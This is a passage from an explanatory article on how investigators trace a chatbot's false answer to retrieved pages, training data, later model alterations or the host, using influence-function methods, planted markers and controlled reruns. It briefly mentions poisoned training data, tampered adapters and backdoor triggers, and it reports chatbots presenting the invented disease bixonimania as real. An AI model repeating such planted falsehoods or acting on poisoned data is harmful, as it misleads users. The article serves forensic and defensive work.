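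Suppose a model has only two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). Page A's gradient is (3, 0) and page B's is (0, 2). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 3 = 6 and B scores 1 × 2 = 2. Dividing each score by the curvature of the weight it comes from gives 0.6 for A and 2 for B, so B has more influence.

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation practical at that size with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's table from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have 280 trillion entries, while the two small tables have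 about 34 million together. Until then, the largest model anyone had studied this way had 300 million weights.

Grosse and colleagues could still search only a fraction of the training corpus. They found that many training sequences each contributed a little to a typical answer, so models seldom just repeated a few documents. A sequence had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. So "Renewing a passport costs 120" should have more influence on an answer about the renewal fee than "120 is the price of renewing a passport".

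Another shortcut is to compress each document's gradient, store it and reuse it for every question. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this with TrackStar, which compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. They used it to score an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion weights. To test each method's top passages, they trained the model for one more step on a passage and measured how much more likely the answer became. TrackStar was best at finding passages that made the answer more likely, while BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages didn't state the fact and only made a common name or type of answer more likely. Influential passages were more likely to state the fact in larger models and after more training.

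### Comparing the estimates with actual retraining

To check influence estimates, researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and measure how the loss on a test question changes. They repeat this many times and compare the order of the actual changes with the order that the method predicted. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran this test on GPT-2, a small older model, with 50 test items and 400 retrained models:

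| Method | How it estimates influence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backward through every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final weights and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final weights and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The methods that look only at the final weights do poorly partly because their mathematics assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop before that. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided this assumption by computing how each training step passed on each document's effect. They also fixed the order of the data and every other random choice, so the same data always produced the same model. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, and removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored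 0.97, while EK-FAC and another older method did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data.

For each answer it traces, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as the training run. That is reasonable for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a frontier model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed for large batches of questions by tracing combinations of them together, though the larger of its two test models had only 92 million weights.

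A high score in this test also doesn't guarantee that a method can find the source of a false claim. The test removes documents at random, but an investigator wants to know what would happen without any of the documents that state the claim.

### Finding planted facts

Researchers can directly measure how well a method traces an answer to its training data by planting a fact that no other document contains. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. With one document per fact, an influence method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared among its first 50 results. Recall for EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard text search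 method, did well throughout because the invented functions had unique names. An investigator whose false claim contains an odd name or number should therefore try an ordinary text search first.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the next token in a document, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

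If the model has learned the false fee so well that it predicts 120 with a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is only 0.01. The token for the false fee then adds almost nothing to the document's score, which comes mostly from the other tokens. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised the average recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

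They also tested the change in the loss on an older set of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how many facts it lost. Accuracy fell by at most 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the changed loss, so the new ranking had evidently included many more of the documents that mattered. Both tests used fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether the change would work as well on a pretraining corpus.

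*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared training data attribution methods on several tasks and found that none performed best on all of them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could therefore choose the method that supports the claim they want to make about a source. An investigator who wants to blame a website for an error should at least report what other methods found.

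### Facts with thousands of sources

When many documents state the same falsehood, a model's error may not trace to any single one. Suppose 1,000 documents give a false passport fee of 120, while 100 give the correct fee of 95, and the model's probabilities match these shares. The false fee then has a probability of 1,000 / 1,100, or 90.9%. Removing one false document lowers this by about 0.008 percentage points, too little to notice. The individual effects of all 1,000 false documents add up to only about 8 points, but removing them together would lower the probability from 90.9% to zero.

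As with retrieved passages, individual scores can't be added together when documents can stand in for one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which removing either of two groups of documents alone has no effect, but removing both changes the result.

A developer can test whether training documents caused an answer by removing every document that makes the claim, including reworded versions, and replacing them with neutral text of the same length. The developer then trains several models with the documents and several without, and checks whether their answers differ more than they ordinarily would between training runs. It is sensible to try this on a small model first, though it may not learn the claim in the same way as a larger one.

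Removing every direct statement of a fact from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts. They then trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact the first had learned, such as Paris and France, and without many of the sentences that mentioned only one part. The first model's accuracy was 20.5%, and the second's was 17.3%.

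That small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The first model got about 660 of the facts right, and the second got 261 of those wrong but roughly 160 others right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice test, because deleting sentences about Warsaw also made the model less likely to choose Warsaw wrongly in questions about other capitals. The second model still got about 60% of the first model's 660 facts right. It may have inferred them from related text or guessed them from common answers.

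When a fact did depend on the removed sentences, the influence methods found few of them. At most 26% of their top ten results mentioned both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66% of the top results mentioned only one part. Some of those results may have influenced the answer, but an investigator looking for a page with a false passport fee would mostly get other pages about passports.

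### What later training does to the trace

Each stage of an assistant's training changes weights that earlier stages set. A page from pretraining may have made 120 a likely answer, fine-tuning on customer conversations may have made the model more likely to state a fee, and a later correction may have lowered the probability of 120 without removing it. An estimate based only on the final weights mixes these effects. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by studying models before fine-tuning, so their results don't directly describe the assistants people use. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models that went through both pretraining and fine-tuning.

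Developers can narrow the search by saving a copy of the model after each stage of training. If the model answers 95 before fine-tuning and 120 afterward, the fine-tuning examples are the obvious place to look, although they may only have brought out something the model had already learned. MAGIC and SOURCE also need copies saved during training. As Quirke and colleagues note, the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so other companies can use these two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

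### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Without the weights or the training corpus, outsiders can't compute influence or search for matching text. They can still collect indirect evidence if they switch off web search and any stored memory, so that they don't mistake a retrieved page for something the model learned in training.

A website's owner can plant a marker, such as a sentence that ends in a random eight-digit code, and later ask new models to complete the sentence. The chance of guessing the code is one in 100 million, so a correct answer is very strong evidence that the page or a copy of it was in the training data. If the model's interface provides probabilities, the owner can detect a weaker trace by checking whether the published code ranks above 999 similar codes that stayed secret, which would happen by chance only once in 1,000 tries. A negative result means little,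 because models don't memorise most text that appears only once in their training data, and filters that remove duplicates may delete extra copies. The marker also has to be on the page before the crawler visits, so this method can't trace a false page from last year unless that page already contains a misspelt name or invented detail that works the same way.

A marker shows that a page was in the training data, but not that the page caused a false answer, since the model may have learned the same falsehood from another source.

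Developers often publish a training cut-off, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. If a false claim first appeared in June and the model's data end in March, the model can't have learned it from those data. But the published date may cover only pretraining, and fine-tuning may have used newer text. A claim from before the cut-off could be in the corpus, but the date alone doesn't show that it is.

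Outside researchers can also compare two versions of a model, one from before a false page appeared and one from after. The versions will differ in other ways too, so the researchers need a control. Suppose a website publishes 20 invented claims, and the researchers write 20 similar ones that nobody publishes. If the old version accepts two claims from each set and the new one accepts 12 of the published claims but only three of the others, the website or its copies probably caused the difference. If the new version accepts 12 from each set, it has become more likely to agree with claims in general.

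### Training-data summaries in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for this information. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary must list all large public datasets, name the crawlers, give the collection period and describe the scraped content. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training* that it must also cover the top 10% of internet domain names by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

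The summaries cover every stage of training, but a provider can describe some private third-party datasets "in a general manner" if they aren't publicly known. The provider might therefore not have to name the supplier of a faulty set of sample answers.

These requirements would seldom identify a false document. A small personal website like the one with the hot-dog ranking would probably fall outside the top 10%, so its absence from the list would not show that the developer had left it out of the training data. A large forum might be on the list, but the list doesn't show which of its millions of pages the developer kept after filtering. A list of domains also can't show whether the crawler saved the passport office's page before or after the fee rose, whereas a dataset manifest with a hash for each file could.

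A summary of a model's training data can help an investigator decide where to look. If it lists a public dataset, anyone can search that dataset for the false claim. If it lists a crawler, the owner of the website that published the claim can check the access log for the crawler's visits during the collection period. Neither check shows whether filtering removed the page before training.

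## Telling which pathway produced a false answer

To trace a false answer, an investigator first has to know whether to search the retrieved passages, the training data or neither. When a chatbot gives the passport fee as 120 instead of 95, the figure may have come from a retrieved page, the model's original training, a later change to the model, the host or a data feed. Asking the same question many times while changing one part of the system at a time usually narrows down the source.

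### The tests in order

1. The investigator saves the record before changing anything. Besides the full prompt and the passages, it should include the model's version, any adapter, the chat template, the sampling settings, the host and the raw replies from data feeds. If a feed supplied the figure 120, the investigation can end here. Nobody should delete a suspicious page yet, because the later tests need it.
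2. The investigator sends the saved prompt again, perhaps 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. An error that keeps returning has a stable cause, while one that appears in two runs of 50 may be due to chance in how the software picks tokens. Errors that cluster at certain hours or on certain servers suggest a fault at the host.
3. The investigator switches off retrieval and stored memory and asks again. If the false figure nearly disappears, it depended on the passages. If it is as common as before, something else is enough to produce it, most often the weights.
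4. The investigator replaces the retrieved passages with ones known to be accurate. If the error disappears both here and without retrieval, the original passages were at fault. If it appears with good passages but not without any, the model is misreading them.
5. The investigator runs the reference weights, which are the files the original developer published, on another host. If the falsehood remains, the model probably had it when the developer released it. If it disappears, either somebody changed the model later or the usual host is at fault.
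6. The investigator compares earlier versions of the deployed model, and the base model without any adapter or fine-tuning, to find the change after which the falsehood appeared.

The count should cover only the specific falsehood, not every wrong answer. If the chatbot outputs 120 with retrieval on but the old fee of 80 with retrieval off, the retrieved passages caused the false 120, even though both answers are wrong.

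Fifty runs are enough to notice most errors that matter. If an error occurs at a rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for a 5% error is 40% with 10 runs and 92% with 50. This assumes that the runs can differ. If the software always picks the most probable token, 50 runs of one prompt reveal little more than a single run, so the investigator also needs reworded versions of the question. The exact wording should still come first, because rewording may remove the trigger of a backdoor.

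A fresh conversation matters because passages from an earlier search stay in the model's input for the rest of the conversation. Once they are gone, the model shouldn't retain them. *Do LLMs retain or leak retrieved knowledge*, a small test by the search-marketing company Search Atlas, found that models using web search answered most questions about a recent event correctly, but those answers did not reappear once search was off.

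Giving a model good passages directly also separates errors in finding a page from errors in reading it. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI tested six models with web search on questions about the news, and the models were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

The table lists how often the falsehood appears under each condition and the most likely source. The runs with reference weights have retrieval off.

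| As deployed | Retrieval off | Good passages | Reference weights, other host | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | A false or outdated passage |
| Often | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Misreading of accurate passages |
| Often | Often | Less often | Often | The developer's original training |
| Often | Often | Less often | Rarely | A later change to the model, or the host |
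| Only at some times or on some servers | The same | The same | Rarely | A fault at the host |
| Rarely, with varying figures | Varying figures | Rarely | Varying figures | Hallucination |

Anything the investigator carries over from one test to the next can mislead. If the application's standing instructions contain the fee of 120 and the investigator copies them into the run with the reference weights, the falsehood will seem to come from the original training. An altered chat template would have the same effect. The investigator should therefore run the reference weights with their developer's own template and nothing else but the question.

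### Two worked cases

The counts below are invented. Two companies' chatbots give the passport fee as 120, and each company asks its chatbot the question 50 times under each condition.

| Runs out of 50 that give the fee as 120 | Travel agency | Visa service |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed, with retrieval | 46 | 44 |
| Retrieval off | 2 | 43 |
| Known-good passages | 1 | 12 |

At the travel agency, switching retrieval off cuts the error from 92% of runs to 4%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and n runs of each, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

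2 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

or 9 percentage points here, so a fall of 88 points can't be due to chance. The model also reads accurate passages properly. The agency should look for the false page among the saved passages, for example with a removal test. The difference between two errors and one is far too small to mean anything.

At the visa service, switching retrieval off lowers the rate of false fee answers by only 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 13. The retrieved passages may contribute a little, but the result suggests that the error comes mainly from the model's weights. The standing instructions, the template or the host could still be responsible.

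Good passages cut the visa service's errors from 44 to 12. A company that ran only this test might wrongly blame its search, because a passage that gives the fee as 95 makes that answer more probable regardless of what made 120 probable in the first place. The odds of the false answer are 43 to 7 (about 6.1) without passages and 12 to 38 (about 0.32) with good ones, a reduction by a factor of about 19.

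At the travel agency, the odds of the false fee are 2 to 48 without passages, so dividing them by the same factor of 19 would leave it in about 0.2% of answers. The visa service still gives the false fee in 24% of answers because its model is very likely to answer 120 without passages. Real models may not combine their initial tendency and the passages this neatly, but the calculation shows how accurate passages can greatly reduce the error without removing it.

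The visa service's search has a fault too. With pages as good as those in the test, the deployed chatbot would have made about 12 errors instead of 44. The log should show whether the search returned irrelevant pages or ones that repeat the falsehood.

### Original training or a later change

Suppose the visa service uses an open model with an adapter, which it downloaded in compressed form and runs on a rented host. Switching to the reference weights on another host changes both the model and the host. Also running the deployed files on the other host separates the two effects. The following counts, also invented, are for 50 runs with retrieval off.

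| Files and host | If the original training is at fault | If somebody altered the model | If the host is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed files, usual host | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Deployed files, other host | 42 | 44 | 1 |
| Reference weights, other host | 43 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison works only if the reference files come from the original developer, which a valid signature can confirm. If the weights are open but the host won't reveal what it runs, an endpoint test can provide indirect evidence.

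When the reference weights give the right fee and the deployed files don't, the visa service can add the adapter, the compression and the template to the reference model one at a time until the error returns. The last part added isn't always the cause, since a tampered original may give the false fee only after compression. The service should therefore also compress the reference weights itself. If the false fee appears then too, the volunteer who made the compressed version may have done nothing wrong.

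If the reference weights give the false fee, the problem predates the adapter and the compression. Someone may have poisoned the training data, honest pages may have contained the error, or the model may be making the same guess each time without any source. If the model also gives 120 as the fee for several other countries, guessing is more likely than a planted fact. To look for a source document, the investigator would need to search the corpus or use influence functions.

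Comparing earlier versions of the model can show when the falsehood entered. Few developers release enough material to do this. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a group of French and English models, comes with all the saved versions and the training data, and includes harmless, deliberate poisoning. Investigators could use it to test how well they can date a planted change.

### Remedies

| Finding | Remedy |
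|---|---|
| False or outdated passage | Correct or remove it, update the index and look for copies |
| Right page missing from the results | Repair the search or add the page |
| Misreading of accurate passages | Change the instructions or use a model that reads better |
| Falsehood from the original training | Supply the correct fact in the prompt, then retrain, edit or replace the model |
| Altered adapter, template or weights | Go back to verified files and check other products that use the same part |
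| Fault at the host | Correct the settings or change hosts |
| Wrong value from a data feed | Disconnect the feed until its supplier or the connector is repaired |
| Hallucination | Provide a reliable source, or have the model decline to answer |

The wrong fix can seem to work for a while. If the travel agency retrained its model but left the false page in the corpus, the page could still produce the error. Better search alone would hide the visa service's error without fixing it. After the repair, the agency and the visa service should each repeat the 50 runs, using the original question and some reworded ones.

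### Where the procedure fails

Many consumer products don't let users control whether the chatbot searches the web. According to OpenAI marketing quoted by CJR, "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". CJR describes such decisions as inconsistent across chatbots. Fifty runs may therefore mix answers produced with and without a search. The developer's API may offer the model without search, but the version or instructions may differ.

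Asking the model about an obscure fact from the past week is one way to check whether search is really off. The model can't have learned the fact in training, so repeated correct answers mean that it still has access to new information. LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark for search agents, uses a similar idea. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written, and the benchmark leaves out prominent events.

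The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that, even with search on, a model may mainly look for pages that support what it learned in training. A model that learned the false fee might search for "passport renewal 120" and find the one page that gives that figure. The log would then contain a false passage that the search found only because the model had already learned the false fee.

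When the same falsehood is in both the passages and the weights, switching off either one changes little. The pattern looks like the visa service's, so the investigator may overlook the false page. To check for this, the investigator can give the saved passages to a different model that answers 95 without retrieval. If that model switches to 120, the passages alone are enough to cause the error, and the company needs to fix both the page and the original model's weights.

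The vendor may also change the model, the search engine or a filter between tests. If the investigator does the runs with retrieval on Monday and those without it on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of retrieval. The investigator can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed model version, mixing the conditions in random order and repeating the original test at the end. If the error appeared in 44 runs the first time but only 10 when the test is repeated under the same conditions, the earlier comparison is no longer reliable.

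### Bixonimania

A hoax shows how hard it is to find the cause of a false answer when nobody has run these tests. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, to see whether chatbots would present it as real. They published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, citing a report in Nature, says that in April Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

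Each paper discloses the hoax in its body but not in its abstract. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and *Bixonimania* (2024) calls its participants "made-up individuals". A system that retrieved only the abstract would have received what looked like an ordinary medical summary.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training on Common Crawl, though she also mentions that chatbots use live information from the internet. Neither her account nor Smithsonian magazine's summary describes a test with search off or specifies which answers used a search. Copilot was built around Microsoft's Bing search engine, so it probably did search. The quoted answers from Gemini and ChatGPT don't show whether those products did.

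The models that gave the April answers are unlikely to have learned the word in pretraining, because the earliest blog post appeared in mid-March 2024. Training and testing take months, so developers usually release a model well after its training data end, as Brave's *API glossary* notes. A live search could have found the word, as probably happened with the hot-dog ranking. The team's papers can't explain most of these answers, because the server posted one on 26 April and the other on 6 May, so the blog posts are the most likely source.

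Some answers may also have been partly hallucinated. Some of the questions named the disease, and a model can elaborate on an unfamiliar name without any source. Others described only discoloured eyelids and blue light. A chatbot that answered one of those with "bixonimania" must have got the word from somewhere, since it would hardly invent the same one by chance. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only symptoms, the chatbot went through conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies before naming bixonimania.

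The source of later answers is harder to determine. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, described bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. The journal Cureus did not retract the paper until March 2026, so for about 16 months both search engines and training crawlers could find a peer-reviewed paper that treated the disease as real. The preprint server withdrew the hoax paper by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on 10 April 2026.

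A copied detail isn't enough to tell whether an AI tool got it through search or training. One tool reported that the disease affects one in 90,000 people, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The abstract of the April preprint gives the same figure, so the tool probably drew on that paper or a text that shares its number, but it could have done so by either route.

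In 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or fringe. Perplexity advertises that its content comes from the web in real time, so its answer more likely came from retrieval. When Straight Arrow News later asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about the symptoms, none mentioned the disease, and all three said it wasn't real when asked directly. By then, news reports had exposed the hoax. The chatbots may have found those reports, or their developers may have changed the models or corrected this one answer.

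Live retrieval is thus the best explanation for the answers of April 2024, but the published evidence doesn't prove it or show that training caused any of the answers. Researchers could still test whether the hoax entered later training data. They could run open models offline, some with training data that end before March 2024 and others with data that end in 2025, and describe the symptoms to each model without naming the disease. If only the newer models named it, they had probably learned the name in training. Only Microsoft's logs from the time could establish why Copilot answered as it did in April 2024.
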